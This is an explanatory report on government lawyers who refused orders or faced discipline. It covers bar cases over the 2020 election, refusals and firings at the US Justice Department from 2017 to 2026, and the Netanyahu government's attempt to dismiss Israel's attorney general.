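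The findings against Eastman covered false statements of fact as well as his legal advice. Lawyers should be free to argue for unpopular readings of the Constitution, and disbarment would be hard to defend if he had only told Trump that Pence could reject electoral votes or delay the count. Pence's counsel, Greg Jacob, told the House January 6 committee that Eastman had conceded the Supreme Court would unanimously reject his theory. As of early November, the justices had not agreed to take the case and had given the State Bar until 16 December 2026 to respond.

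### Jeffrey Clark

Clark's case is harder because he was a Justice Department official and his letter to Georgia was never sent. D.C.'s disciplinary counsel charged him in mid-2022 with attempted dishonesty and attempted serious interference with the administration of justice.

The board accepted that Clark believed there had been fraud. But he had written that the department itself had "identified significant concerns", and his superiors had repeatedly told him that it had not. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goons Scramble to Save Loyalist Behind Election Plot* reports that the board therefore concluded he knew the claim was false. D.C.'s rules forbid attempted as well as completed misconduct, so it did not matter that Rosen and Donoghue had refused to sign.

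The board punished Clark for his campaign to have the letter sent after he had learned that its main claim was untrue, not for drafting it. America First Legal, a conservative group that filed a brief for Clark, quotes the board's remark that neither the disciplinary counsel nor the hearing committee had found that his email of 28 December broke any rule.

The hearing committee had recommended a two-year suspension. On 31 July 2025 a majority of the board recommended disbarment instead, because Clark had "attempted to engage in flagrant dishonesty", as Bloomberg Law's *Jeffrey Clark Faces Disbarment Over 2020 Election* (2025) reported. The majority cleared him of the charge about the administration of justice. Two members, including Robert Walker, who now chairs the board, thought disbarment too harsh and had found no case in which the court had disbarred anyone "over a single dishonest statement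 supported by a false citation".

The D.C. Court of Appeals does not appear to have ruled yet. It ordered Clark to explain why it should not suspend him in the meantime. The Daily Beast reported in May 2026 that he was suspended, but the bar's records still listed him in good standing, according to Iyer and Polantz (2026), *Justice Department sues DC's attorney disciplinary authorities*. The dispute has cost millions of dollars, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jeff Clark's yearslong disbarment fight tests reach of DC Bar*.

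### Four other lawyers and a failed case

Rudy Giuliani led Trump's legal challenges to the election. A D.C. panel found that he "claimed massive election fraud but had no evidence of it", according to MS NOW's *Rudy Giuliani disbarred in D.C. over 2020 election scheme*. Kenneth Chesebro helped devise the rival slates of electors. Jenna Ellis and Sidney Powell promoted the fraud claims in public, and Powell also did so in court.

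| Lawyer | Body | Finding | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudy Giuliani | New York appeals court; D.C. Court of Appeals | Repeated false statements about the election | Disbarment in both places, 2024 |
| Kenneth Chesebro | New York appeals court | Conviction for a serious crime, after he pleaded guilty in Georgia to conspiring to file false documents | Disbarment, 2025 |
| Jenna Ellis | Colorado's disciplinary judge | Reckless false statements; later, a guilty plea in Georgia to aiding false statements | Censure, 2023; three-year suspension, 2024 |
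| Sidney Powell | Texas courts | No misconduct proved | None |

The case against Powell failed partly because it was poorly prepared. A Texas judge dismissed it in February 2023 after finding that the bar's lawyers had mislabelled exhibits and offered too little evidence, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2024. Between the two rulings, Powell pleaded guilty in Georgia to conspiring to interfere with the performance of election duties.

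In December 2024 the Texas Supreme Court also stopped the state bar from disciplining Brent Webster, the state attorney general's first assistant, over the suit that asked the US Supreme Court to throw out other states' results. It ruled on separation-of-powers grounds, holding that the court receiving a filing should police it. Eastman now makes a similar argument.

### The Justice Department's counterattack

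On 5 March 2026 the Justice Department proposed a rule that would let the attorney general review ethics complaints about the department's current and former lawyers before any state bar did. The bar would have to pause its own investigation when asked. If a bar refused, the department would "take appropriate action" to prevent interference, according to the text quoted in Law & Crime's *AG Pam Bondi claims 'right' to take over state bar investigations*. ABC News' *DOJ proposes policy aimed at limiting state bar ethics probes* reports that the department did not define this action.

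The department says that activists have "weaponized" bar complaints and that fear of them discourages its lawyers from arguing forcefully for the government. Earlier administrations of both parties tried to exempt federal prosecutors from some state ethics rules, according to WKNO's *DOJ wants to shield its lawyers from outside scrutiny* (2026). Congress responded by passing the McDade-Murtha Amendment, which critics say the new proposal violates.

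The proposal drew more than a million comments, and early reviews suggested that the great majority opposed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ's Disciplinary Proceeding Lawsuit Undermines Legal Ethics* (2026). Mark Recktenwald, a former chief justice of Hawaii who co-wrote the article, also opposes the proposal. According to Davis Vanguard's *Critics Warn DOJ Rule Could Weaken Accountability for Federal Prosecutors* (2026), the State Bar of California wrote that the department can reprimand, suspend or fire its lawyers but cannot take away their licences, so someone it dismissed for serious misconduct could keep practising. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubted that the department disciplines its own people effectively. An attorney general would also be reviewing complaints against lawyers who had followed the attorney general's own orders. The department does not seem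 to have issued a final rule.

On 13 May the Justice Department sued the District of Columbia, its disciplinary bodies and its highest court to stop the case against Clark. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the department argues that a local body may not regulate federal officials' work, and that punishing internal deliberations intrudes on the president's control of the executive branch. It adds that the president's immunity under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. United States* would mean little if his lawyers could lose their licences for advising him. The board had already rejected that argument, reasoning that the ruling protects only the president. Recktenwald and his co-author warn that the department's version of immunity would cover deliberations in which the president took no part. They also call the suit premature, because the D.C. court may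 yet reject the board's recommendation or choose a lighter sanction.

Twenty state attorneys general oppose the suit and accuse the department of trying to "upend a centuries-old system of attorney discipline", according to Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*. In August, former Justice Department leaders filed a brief supporting the suit (Sawicki, 2026), and the department urged the judge not to dismiss it, according to Knezevich (2026), in *DOJ Urges Court Not To Dismiss Suit Against DC Bar*. No ruling seems to have followed. William Barr and two other former attorneys general had already backed Clark in the disciplinary case itself. Barr's support carries some weight because he had publicly rejected the claim of widespread fraud in December 2020.

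The department has lost in a related case. In February 2025 Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney for Washington, told Georgetown University's law school that his office would not hire its students while it taught "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A retired California judge complained, and in March 2026 D.C.'s disciplinary counsel charged Martin with violating his oath to support the Constitution. A second charge concerns his private contact with the judges of the D.C. Court of Appeals. He asked them to suspend the disciplinary counsel and dismiss the case, according to Law & Crime's *Panicked Trump pardon attorney pestered judges for 'face-to-face' time amid bar probe*.

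Martin tried to move the proceedings to federal court, with the department's support. On 24 November Judge Christopher Cooper sent them back, ruling that the board is not a "State court", so the federal law Martin relied on did not apply. But he called Martin's worries about local interference with federal prosecutors "well taken". He wrote that prosecutors should not face disciplinary investigations that stem only from an administration's enforcement priorities (quoted in Raw Story, *MAGA ex-prosecutor's bid to evade bar charges blows up*, 2026). He said he would urge the board to consider Martin's claim of immunity as early as possible.

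### Candid advice and unequal treatment

The department's best argument is that lawyers who fear losing their licences will give overly cautious advice. A lawyer might face a bar charge for approving a president's plan but is unlikely to face one for refusing. Some lawful plans could therefore be abandoned because no lawyer wanted to sign them.

The argument is weak in Clark's case. He was free to propose the letter, defend his view of the election and be overruled. He got into trouble for trying to have the department make a claim about its own investigations that he had been told was false. A rule against that leaves plenty of room for candid advice, which D.C. also requires lawyers to give. Drafts do often contain statements that people will correct later, as the department replies, but Clark's superiors had given him the correction and he kept pushing the original.

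The first charge against Martin does not fit the defence that discipline punishes only dishonesty, because the disciplinary counsel accuses him of violating the First and Fifth Amendments, not of lying to Georgetown. A bar that can punish officials for misjudging the Constitution has much more power over policy than one that can punish only lies. Martin's threat may well have been unconstitutional, but a court could have decided that in an ordinary lawsuit.

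The evidence of uneven treatment is mixed. The department compares Clark with Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer who pleaded guilty to altering a document used to obtain a surveillance warrant on a former Trump campaign adviser. D.C. suspended him for one year. Clinesmith had admitted his guilt and negotiated the sanction, which explains some of the difference. But his falsehood had real consequences, and the board's two dissenters also worried about consistency. The department also cites insulting posts about Supreme Court justices by one of the lawyers prosecuting Clark, which look bad but do not change what Clark did.

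Outcomes also vary between states. According to Townhall's *Barfare* (2026), Eastman notes in his petition that Texas, Utah and Georgia did not discipline lawyers for similar election work. Not all complaints come from the left. *US district judge faces ethics complaint tied to Biden DOJ* (Deese, 2026) describes one accusing a Biden-appointed judge of dishonesty during her earlier work at the Justice Department.

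### Does discipline change behaviour?

Nobody seems to have measured whether bar discipline makes government lawyers more likely to refuse. Activists hope that it will. America First Legal quotes groups that file complaints as wanting "a system of deterrence", and an adviser to one of them said that the "littler fish" among Trump's election lawyers were probably more vulnerable. After the 2026 midterms some Justice Department appointees reportedly began to worry about their licences, though that worry may not lead them to refuse. The department's efforts to block discipline suggest that it thinks its lawyers pay attention to the threat, but it also has an interest in exaggerating the effect.

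Other evidence suggests that bar discipline has a weak effect. The officials who stopped Clark in January 2021 acted before any of these cases began. Clark was running a White House regulatory office when the board recommended his disbarment, and Martin was the president's pardon attorney when he was charged. A lawyer whose next job depends on the same political movement has less to fear from a disciplinary board than one who hopes to join an ordinary law firm.

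Discipline is also slow. Clark pressed to have his letter sent for six days, and almost six years later the court has yet to rule on his discipline. The 2024 presidential election did not test whether lawyers had become more cautious, because Trump won and his opponent conceded.

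## Refusals, firings and departures at the US Justice Department, 2017–2026

Bar disciplinary cases take years, but a president can remove a lawyer within hours of a refusal. Donald Trump did this ten days into his first term. In his second, his appointees warned lawyers in advance that refusing could cost them their jobs, took a case away from an office that would not drop it, and replaced a US attorney who would not bring the charges Trump wanted. They nearly always found someone to sign, though in one instance the signature proved invalid in court.

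### Sally Yates and the travel ban

On Friday 27 January 2017 Trump signed an order that barred travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries for 90 days, suspended refugee admissions and shut out Syrian refugees indefinitely. Sally Yates, President Obama's deputy attorney general, was running the Justice Department until the Senate confirmed Trump's nominee, Jeff Sessions. Department lawyers spent the weekend defending the order in court, and some told judges they did not know enough about it, according to Michigan Public's *Trump Fires Acting Attorney General For Refusing To Defend Immigration Order* (2017). At about 5 p.m. on Monday Yates wrote to them that the department would not defend the order while she was in charge, unless she became convinced that it should.

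Yates objected that OLC's review of the order had ignored what Trump's allies said about its purpose. Rudy Giuliani had just told Fox News that Trump wanted a "Muslim ban" and had asked advisers how to do it legally.

Trump fired her that evening and replaced her with Dana Boente, the US attorney for eastern Virginia, who promised to defend the order. Boente's office had already been working on it for days.

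Some of the sharpest criticism came from Jack Goldsmith, who had refused to support part of President Bush's surveillance programme in 2004. In *Quick Thoughts On Sally Yates’ Unpersuasive Statement*, Goldsmith (2017) accepted that Yates could decide what the department would defend until the president overruled her. But she had said only that she was not convinced the order was lawful, and the department normally defends a president's order if it can make reasonable arguments for it, leaving judges to decide whether those arguments are right. Goldsmith thought that an attorney general who found the policy morally intolerable should tell the president so and resign if he disagreed.

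Marty Lederman, another former OLC lawyer, answered on Just Security that if Yates had resigned, she would have passed the problem to the next official in line, with Sessions only days from arriving. By refusing and waiting to be fired, she made Trump choose someone who was willing. Lederman also read her letter as a tactful way of saying that the order was unconstitutional. He agreed that Trump was entitled to remove her.

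Goldsmith was right about the usual standard, and Yates would have had a stronger case if she had said plainly that the order was unlawful. But his alternative would have produced the same result, since the department was going to defend the order either way. In a letter to Sessions that February, Senator Charles Grassley (2017) wrote that Yates might have "substantially harmed" the government's initial defence, and he asked for her emails. Judges blocked the order within a week of her dismissal, and Trump replaced it in March. In June 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a third version by five votes to four.

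### The memo of 5 February 2025

Trump's first term left the department's career staff largely in place. Under administrations of both parties, lawyers with moral or ethical objections could ask to leave a case or decline to sign a brief, according to the Brennan Center's *The Department of Justice’s Broken Accountability System* (2025). The government could still go ahead without them, but judges could tell from a missing name that something was wrong. In 2020 the department asked to drop its case against Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, who had pleaded guilty to lying to federal investigators. A career prosecutor withdrew, and only a political appointee signed the request. In a rare step, the judge appointed a retired judge to review it, and the dispute ended only when Trump pardoned Flynn.

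On her first day as attorney general, Pam Bondi overrode the old practice by threatening to discipline lawyers who, because of their political views, refused to sign briefs or appear in court. She wrote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Zealous Advocacy on Behalf of the United States* (2025) that such refusals deprive the president "of the benefit of his lawyers".

Read literally, the memo allows a lawyer to object to an argument they think is dishonest, since that objection is professional and not political. In practice, the lawyer's superiors decide whether an objection is professional or political. Sean Coffey, a former general counsel of the Navy, told Pierga that an attorney general may properly tell lawyers to put their client's interests first, but that it was unusual to add that they could lose their jobs.

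Lawyers also had fewer places to complain. The administration ousted the head of the department's professional ethics office, who had worked there for nearly 38 years, and fired the special counsel who protects whistleblowers across the government. It left the board that hears civil servants' appeals without a quorum for months.

### The Eric Adams case

Eight days after Bondi's memo, her deputies used it against a prosecutor the same administration had chosen. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in Manhattan had charged New York's mayor, Eric Adams, with bribery and fraud. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general and a former defence lawyer for Trump, ordered them to drop the case "without prejudice", which meant the government could bring it back later. He argued that the previous US attorney had pursued Adams for political ends and that the case kept the mayor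 from helping with immigration enforcement.

Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney, refused. In her letter to Bondi, she argued that Adams was asking for leniency because he held an office that could help the president (Sassoon 2025). She reasoned that prosecutors may not use a prosecution to influence a politician's politics, just as they may not punish him for his politics. Bove had compared the deal to the exchange of the Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout for an American prisoner. Sassoon replied that Russia had been free to refuse that exchange, whereas Adams was offering to help enforce federal law, which he had no right to obstruct.

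She rejected the claim of political bias because career prosecutors had recommended the charges and Bove did not question the evidence. She also thought the plan to reconsider the charges after the mayoral election contradicted both of his reasons, because Adams would still govern under threat of prosecution and Trump's appointees would now decide whether to carry it out. In a footnote she described a meeting on 31 January at which Adams's lawyers had "repeatedly urged what amounted to a quid pro quo". She wrote that Bove had rebuked a prosecutor for taking notes and ordered the notes collected.

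Bove (2025) accepted her resignation on 13 February. He wrote that she had no authority to contest a finding made under the policy of an elected president, and quoted Bondi's memo. He denied any bargain, and said the remark about notes had come up in a conversation about leaks. He put two of the case's prosecutors on leave while the department investigated them, and transferred the case to Washington. His argument that courts very rarely stop the government from dropping a prosecution was well supported.

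Sassoon's refusal seems unlikely to have been partisan, since she had clerked for Justice Antonin Scalia and belonged to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. At least six other prosecutors resigned, including the acting heads of the Criminal Division and of the Public Integrity Section, which handles corruption cases, according to Axios' *Trump's DOJ is at war with its own prosecutors*. Hagan Scotten, one of the prosecutors on leave, told Bove that he would eventually find someone who was "enough of a fool or enough of a coward" to file the motion.

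On Friday 14 February, Bove gathered the remaining public integrity prosecutors and gave them an hour to choose someone to sign the motion, threatening that he might fire them all. Edward Sullivan, a senior lawyer in the section, agreed to sign to take the pressure off his colleagues, according to a Reuters account cited by The Independent, so Scotten's insult seems unfair to him. The motion carried the names of Bove, Sullivan and a Criminal Division supervisor (Michigan Public, 2025).

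On 2 April Judge Dale Ho dismissed the case, but with prejudice, so the government could never revive it. NACDL's *United States v. Adams*, a summary by an association of defence lawyers, explains that he could not make the department prosecute. But he thought leaving the charges available would make the mayor's freedom appear to depend on carrying out Trump's immigration policy. "Everything here smacks of a bargain," he wrote, according to the Associated Press (2025). Good Morning America's *Mayor Eric Adams' case dismissed with prejudice despite Trump admin's request* reported that the department called the prosecution "political weaponization and a waste of resources".

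Adams therefore escaped trial, which Sassoon had tried to prevent, but the administration lost its hold over him, probably in part because of the refusals. Without Sassoon's letter the public might never have heard about the meeting of 31 January, and the judge would have had much less reason to look closely at a routine motion with routine signatures. Bove's career did not suffer, and the Senate narrowly confirmed him as a federal appeals judge that July.

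### Erez Reuveni's admission

In April 2025 Erez Reuveni, the acting deputy director of the Office of Immigration Litigation, told a federal judge in Maryland that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to a prison in El Salvador by mistake, which officials had already conceded in writing. The department suspended Reuveni the next day and then fired him. He had not been trying to stop a policy, and he had defended many of the first Trump administration's immigration measures.

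Bondi said on Fox News that Reuveni had "argued against Homeland Security and [the] State Department". The solicitor general, D. John Sauer, told the Supreme Court that Reuveni's "inappropriate statements" did not represent the government's position. Reuveni later filed a whistleblower complaint accusing senior officials, including Bove, of planning to defy court orders and mislead judges. He said he had also refused to sign an appeal brief that called Abrego Garcia a terrorist, because he knew of no evidence for the claim. The department denies his allegations.

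Bondi's memo applied to lawyers who refuse to argue a case, and Reuveni's firing extended it to lawyers who argue the case but refuse to hide a damaging fact. Because every American lawyer has a duty of candour to the court, some of Reuveni's colleagues now had to choose between risking their jobs and risking their licences. In Bloomberg's *Under Trump, DOJ Makes Errors in Court, Testing Judges’ Patience* (2026), a former department lawyer said some lawyers had become wary of pressing agencies about whether their information was accurate.

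Two other officials lost their jobs soon after giving unwelcome advice. Liz Oyer, the department's pardon attorney, says she was dismissed hours after she declined to recommend restoring the gun rights of the actor Mel Gibson, a friend of the president. Joseph Tirrell, its chief ethics officer, had advised that Bondi could not accept a free invitation to a football final, and he lost his job just before the match. The department says it never overruled his advice and that Bondi had ethics approval to attend.

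### Erik Siebert and Lindsey Halligan

In September 2025 Trump publicly urged Bondi to prosecute James Comey, the former FBI director, and Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump for fraud. Erik Siebert, the US attorney for eastern Virginia and Trump's own nominee for the post, thought the evidence was too weak, and the administration forced him out. Tucker and Durkin Richer (2026), in *How the Trump administration erased centuries of Justice Department experience*, describe his replacement, Lindsey Halligan, as a White House aide who had never been a federal prosecutor.

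Halligan had only days to charge Comey because the five-year limit for charges over his September 2020 testimony to Congress was about to expire. She presented the case to the grand jury herself and was the only prosecutor to sign the indictment. In October she also obtained charges against James. One judge found that she had made serious missteps in presenting the Comey case.

On 24 November 2025 another judge, Cameron Currie, threw out both indictments because Halligan had never lawfully held her post. The attorney general may appoint an interim US attorney for 120 days, after which the district's judges choose one to serve until the Senate confirms a nominee. Siebert's 120 days had run out in May, and the judges had kept him on. Currie ruled that Bondi could neither start a new 120-day term by naming someone else nor save the indictments by approving Halligan's work afterwards.

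The career prosecutors' reluctance mattered because Halligan had worked alone, so no other prosecutor's authority could support her indictments. In Nevada and California, judges had also found that Trump's acting US attorneys held office unlawfully, but they let indictments stand because other prosecutors had handled the cases. Currie dismissed the charges without prejudice, and the department appealed. But the time limit for charging Comey over his testimony had passed, and in December two grand juries declined to re-indict James.

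The administration found a willing lawyer, as opinion shoppers usually do, but failed because a statute restricted whom it could appoint. That statute came into play because Siebert refused to sign the charges. If he had signed them, they might well have survived at least until trial.

The fight also damaged unrelated work in the same office. Michael Ben'Ary, who led its national security unit, was prosecuting a man accused of taking part in the 2021 bombing at Kabul airport that killed 13 American service members. Trump had boasted of the arrest in a speech to Congress. On 1 October the department fired Ben'Ary, hours after a commentator suggested that he had resisted the Comey prosecution, in which he had played no part. Another prosecutor on the bombing case, Comey's son-in-law, had resigned over Comey's indictment a few days earlier. Ben'Ary had no time to tell colleagues where he had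 saved important files, and the trial, due that December, was postponed.

### Who left, and why

In January 2026 an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Within days, several federal prosecutors in Minnesota resigned, including Joseph Thompson, who had led the office's large fraud cases. They reportedly objected to pressure to investigate Good's widow and to the exclusion of state investigators from the case. Their resignations came close to a joint refusal, though they did not fully explain them in public. Supervisors in the Civil Rights Division gave notice at about the same time, but the department said they had asked for early retirement before the shooting.

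Nobody has published a count of refusals. The larger figures combine many kinds of departure and come mostly from the administration's critics. Reuters counted 69 departures among the Federal Programs Branch's roughly 110 lawyers by July 2025. That count began as a list compiled by former department lawyers, and reporters confirmed all but four of the names, according to Common Dreams' *DOJ Unit That Defends Trump Policies Sees Exodus of Lawyers* (2025). Some former branch lawyers said they could not defend policies they thought unlawful, or feared pressure to misstate facts. Others cited exhaustion.

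The Office of Immigration Litigation, which once had more than 300 lawyers, has lost at least 100 since January 2025, according to Hidalgo's *DOJ’s Office of Immigration Litigation Faces Severe Attorney Shortage*, a bulletin from the immigrant-rights group RAICES. David McConnell, who ran the office's appeals section, left after the department abruptly reassigned him to a task force on cities that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. By the end of May 2025, nearly 250 of the Civil Rights Division's lawyers, about 70 per cent, had left or planned to leave.

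Justice Connection estimates that more than 6,400 employees left the department in 2025, including agents and support staff as well as lawyers, and that the department had about 108,000 employees at the end of the year. More than 230 of those who left were fired, some apparently because of cases they had worked on. The group also calculated from federal personnel data that the department lost about a quarter of its lawyers that year. The department says it has hired more than 3,400 career lawyers since Trump took office. Neither figure shows how many lawyers remain, because one counts departures and the other counts hires.

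Buyouts are especially hard to classify. The deferred resignation programme paid employees until the end of September 2025 if they agreed to resign. One Defense Department lawyer told the *ABA Journal* that ideology was not his main reason for accepting. He wanted to move home to Hawaii, where his father was ill. Cheyenne Chambers, a civil rights lawyer at the Justice Department, turned down the first offer. Her superiors then told her section to drop discrimination cases it had spent years preparing, and reassigned her without telling her boss. She accepted the second offer. Both departures count as buyouts in the statistics, though Chambers's was much closer to a refusal.

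The prosecutors fired after working on the Capitol riot or the criminal cases against Trump are a separate group, because most of them had not refused anything. The department punished them for work that earlier leaders had assigned. Other government lawyers may still have learned from the firings that following orders now will not protect them under the next administration.

At least four senior political appointees resigned after the midterm elections of November 2026, according to The Week's *What does the Department of Justice’s post-midterms exodus mean for MAGA?*: Harmeet Dhillon, head of the Civil Rights Division; Brett Shumate, head of the Civil Division; John Eisenberg, head of the National Security Division; and Jason Reding Quiñones, a US attorney in Florida who was investigating officials involved in earlier inquiries into Trump. All four had carried out the administration's policies,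 and none is known to have left over an order. Some turnover is normal after midterms, and Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, as CBS News noted, so these officials could expect investigations.

### The cost in court

By August 2025 the department was defending more than 450 lawsuits against Trump's policies. In about one in seven of them, at least one government lawyer had left the department, moved to other work or withdrawn without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Lawyers Show Strain in Seeking Delays for Trump EO Cases* (2025). Lawyers asked judges for more time because they could not keep up, and one in Washington called his office "overwhelmed". To cope, the department sent more of its national policy cases to local US attorneys' offices, where some lawyers had little experience with them.

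Errors in court followed the departures. In March 2026 alone, the department told a Manhattan judge that for months it had defended immigration arrests at courthouses by citing a memo that did not authorise them. The judge ordered the government to preserve its internal messages, often a sign that an inquiry may follow. That month the department also corrected false statements it had made to a court in Rhode Island about its demands for voter records. One of its lawyers apologised for missing a deadline in Washington state, citing "unfamiliarity" with local procedure.

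Staff losses explain only part of this. The government blamed the Manhattan error on a lawyer at the immigration agency, and an official in another case blamed the agency's haste. The number and pace of the administration's contested orders would strain even a fully staffed department. But experienced lawyers are the most likely to notice when an agency's account doesn't make sense, and after Reuveni's firing they had less reason to say so.

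Judges normally presume that government lawyers have checked their facts and are acting in good faith. This "presumption of regularity" means the government doesn't have to prove every routine claim. By October 2025, according to the Brennan Center, judges appointed by both parties had accused department lawyers of failing in these duties. A judge in New Jersey later said that the federal prosecutors in his district had lost "the confidence and the trust of this court".

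Few policies have stopped because the government had no lawyer to defend them. The department has found lawyers for case after case, and says it has defeated many of the lawsuits "all the way up to the Supreme Court". Its losses are hard to attribute to weak lawyering. Hidalgo cites an analysis in which judges ruled against the government's immigration detention practices about 90 per cent of the time, but they would probably have rejected many of the same arguments from the lawyers who left. Missed deadlines and false statements have mostly lost the government time and credibility, and its opponents can take advantage of both. RAICES now advises immigration lawyers not to agree to the government's requests for extra time.

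## Israel's attorney general against the Netanyahu government, 2023–2026

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government spent nine months of 2025 trying to dismiss Israel's attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, who had repeatedly opposed it in court. She was still in office at the start of December 2026 because Israeli governments cannot replace their chief lawyer at will. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump fired Sally Yates a few hours after she refused to defend his travel ban.

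### An adviser whose advice binds

The attorney general's Hebrew title means "legal adviser to the government", but she also represents the state in court and heads the prosecution service. She is a non-partisan lawyer who serves a single six-year term and stays in office when the government changes. Naftali Bennett's government appointed Baharav-Miara in February 2022, and Netanyahu returned to power that December.

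Ministers must also follow her legal advice unless a court disagrees. The Supreme Court established this rule in 1993, in cases about whether the prime minister had to dismiss two politicians charged with corruption. If ministers and the attorney general disagree about a lawsuit, the state's lawyers argue her position, though they may mention the government's. Ministers can have their own lawyer only if she agrees, as the Israel Democracy Institute's *Back Into the Abyss* explains.

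The rules for appointing and dismissing an attorney general grew out of a scandal in 1997, during Netanyahu's first term. His choice for the post, Roni Bar-On, resigned within days amid allegations that the appointment was part of a deal to help Aryeh Deri, a politician on trial for corruption. A commission under Meir Shamgar, a former Supreme Court president, recommended safeguards, which the government adopted in 2000. A five-member committee screens candidates: a retired Supreme Court judge, a former justice minister or attorney general, a member of the Knesset (parliament), a practising lawyer and an academic. The government must also consult this committee before dismissing an attorney general, which it may do for misconduct, incapacity or a criminal investigation, or because long-running disagreements prevent effective cooperation.

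### What she refused to defend

Baharav-Miara first clashed with the new government over Deri, the leader of the ultra-Orthodox party Shas. He became interior and health minister in December 2022, less than a year after receiving a suspended sentence for tax offences. Baharav-Miara told the Supreme Court that the appointment was extremely unreasonable and refused to defend it, so a private lawyer argued for Netanyahu. In January 2023 the court struck down the appointment by ten votes to one, and Netanyahu dismissed Deri four days later. Deri remained party leader and one of Netanyahu's closest allies.

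That month the justice minister, Yariv Levin, also announced an overhaul of the legal system that would weaken the Supreme Court and give ministers more control over government lawyers. Netanyahu had been on trial for corruption since 2020, and a conflict-of-interest arrangement barred him from matters that could affect his case. On 23 March he said he would take charge of the overhaul. Baharav-Miara wrote to him the next day that his involvement was illegal. He ignored the warning, and no court penalised him for it. He suspended the legislation on 27 March because of the mass protests and general strike that followed his decision to fire the defence minister, who had called for a pause.

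In July 2023 the Knesset passed one part of the overhaul, a law that stopped judges from reviewing whether decisions by the cabinet and ministers were reasonable, a test they had used against Deri's appointment. Baharav-Miara asked the Supreme Court to strike the law down, and a private lawyer again represented the government. On 1 January 2024 the full court of fifteen judges annulled the law by eight votes to seven. This was the most important result of her opposition, although private petitioners had brought the case and would have done so without her.

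Baharav-Miara had a more mixed record in the case of Ronen Bar, the head of the domestic security agency Shin Bet. She told Netanyahu that he could not begin dismissing Bar until lawyers had examined the basis for it, but the cabinet voted to fire him in March 2025, while his agency was investigating links between Netanyahu's aides and Qatar. The Supreme Court froze the decision, but Bar announced in late April that he would resign anyway. On 21 May the court ruled that the dismissal had been unlawful. JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court rules firing of security agency chief 'unlawful'* reports that the court found a "thin and shaky factual foundation" for the dismissal and criticised the government for not consulting the advisory committee on senior appointments.

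The next day Netanyahu named General David Zini as Bar's successor, and Baharav-Miara challenged that too, as Lawfare reported. Zini took over in October, after the advisory committee approved him. She had won the argument about procedure, but Netanyahu still replaced Bar with his own choice.

### Working around her

Ministers could ask Baharav-Miara to let them hire private counsel, as they had in the Deri case. In the six years before this government, ministers made four requests and attorneys general approved two. By August 2025 Netanyahu's government had made 28, and she had approved 18. The Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank that opposed her dismissal, also says the court had generally sided with her in the cases it had decided. Her approvals weaken the claim that she left the government undefended, but in the other ten cases ministers had to rely on state lawyers who were arguing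 against them.

A private lawyer can argue for a minister in court, but civil servants still have to follow the attorney general's advice. In August 2025 Shlomo Karhi, the communications minister, wrote to his staff that the attorney general's decisions no longer bound them. His ministry's legal adviser sent them a letter correcting him, and a Supreme Court judge called Karhi's letter "contrary to basic tenets about the rule of law". Axios, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that several ministers said they would stop inviting her to meetings and disregard her opinions. Levin had the locks changed at the Justice Ministry's Tel Aviv office, which she regularly used.

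In July 2026 the Knesset passed Karhi's law loosening the regulation of broadcasters. Karhi thanked Netanyahu for giving him the task, although the conflict-of-interest arrangement barred Netanyahu from media policy. Karhi later said that he had received a second legal opinion, which cleared the prime minister's involvement. A judge temporarily blocked the provisions due to take effect immediately. In September Baharav-Miara asked the court to freeze the whole law, partly because an election campaign was under way, according to The Times of Israel's *Attorney general asks court to freeze Karhi's media law*.

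By then ministers were also defying the judges. In June 2026 the court issued an interim decision against the government's appointments to the commercial broadcasting regulator, and the cabinet resolved not to respect it. Sharon, in *High Court annuls controversial government appointments to broadcast regulator*, calls the resolution unprecedented. The judges later annulled three of the appointments, including that of the chair, a witness in Netanyahu's trial.

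### The attempt to dismiss her

Levin began the dismissal on 5 March 2025 with an 85-page letter to his fellow ministers. He accused Baharav-Miara of derailing policies and appointments, refusing to represent the government or doing it badly, and enforcing the law selectively. She replied on 23 March that the 2000 rules did not provide for a vote of no confidence, and that what Levin called disagreements came from her insistence that the government obey the law. The cabinet unanimously voted no confidence in her, and she refused to resign.

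Under the rules, Levin then had to go to the vetting committee, where he was likely to lose. Two of its five seats were empty, and he could not find a former justice minister or attorney general willing to fill one and support him. On 8 June the cabinet therefore gave the committee's role in dismissals to a panel of five ministers. The panel would hold a hearing, and the cabinet could then dismiss the attorney general with the votes of three-quarters of its members.

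Baharav-Miara boycotted the ministers' hearing because she considered the new procedure illegal. The ministers recommended her dismissal on 20 July, and the cabinet approved it unanimously on 4 August. Netanyahu did not vote because of his trial, but The Media Line's *Israel's High Court Blocks Government's Firing of Attorney General* reports that he too accused her of selective enforcement.

Noam Sohlberg, the court's deputy president and a leading conservative, had refused in July to intervene before the government acted. On the day the government dismissed her, he suspended the dismissal and ordered that her powers and her working relationship with the government stay the same in the meantime. In September nine judges proposed that the government return to the old procedure. Levin answered that only the government would decide who its legal adviser was, according to All Israel News' *Israeli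 High Court to government*.

On 14 December 2025 seven judges, including Sohlberg, unanimously annulled the new procedure and the attorney general's dismissal. Isaac Amit, the court's president, wrote that the government had not justified abandoning the Shamgar rules and had changed them only after announcing that it wanted to remove her. The government had filed a perfunctory written response and sent nobody to the hearing. The court also ordered the government to pay the petitioners 90,000 shekels, about $28,000, in costs, according to JNS's *Israeli High Court cancels government's decision to fire attorney general*.

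Karhi urged the government to defy the ruling, bar the attorney general from its offices and appoint a replacement. Levin said that no court in the world would force a government to keep an attorney general it did not trust. But under the ruling the government could still dismiss her by following the 2000 procedure, as The Jerusalem Post noted.

### The law of July 2026

The coalition turned to legislation, and on 2 June 2026 a bill to divide the attorney general's job passed its first reading by 65 votes to 47. It would have created an independent prosecutor general, whom the government would choose from a public committee's list for a single six-year term. The attorney general would have kept the advisory work and the civil cases, but would have left office with the government that appointed her.

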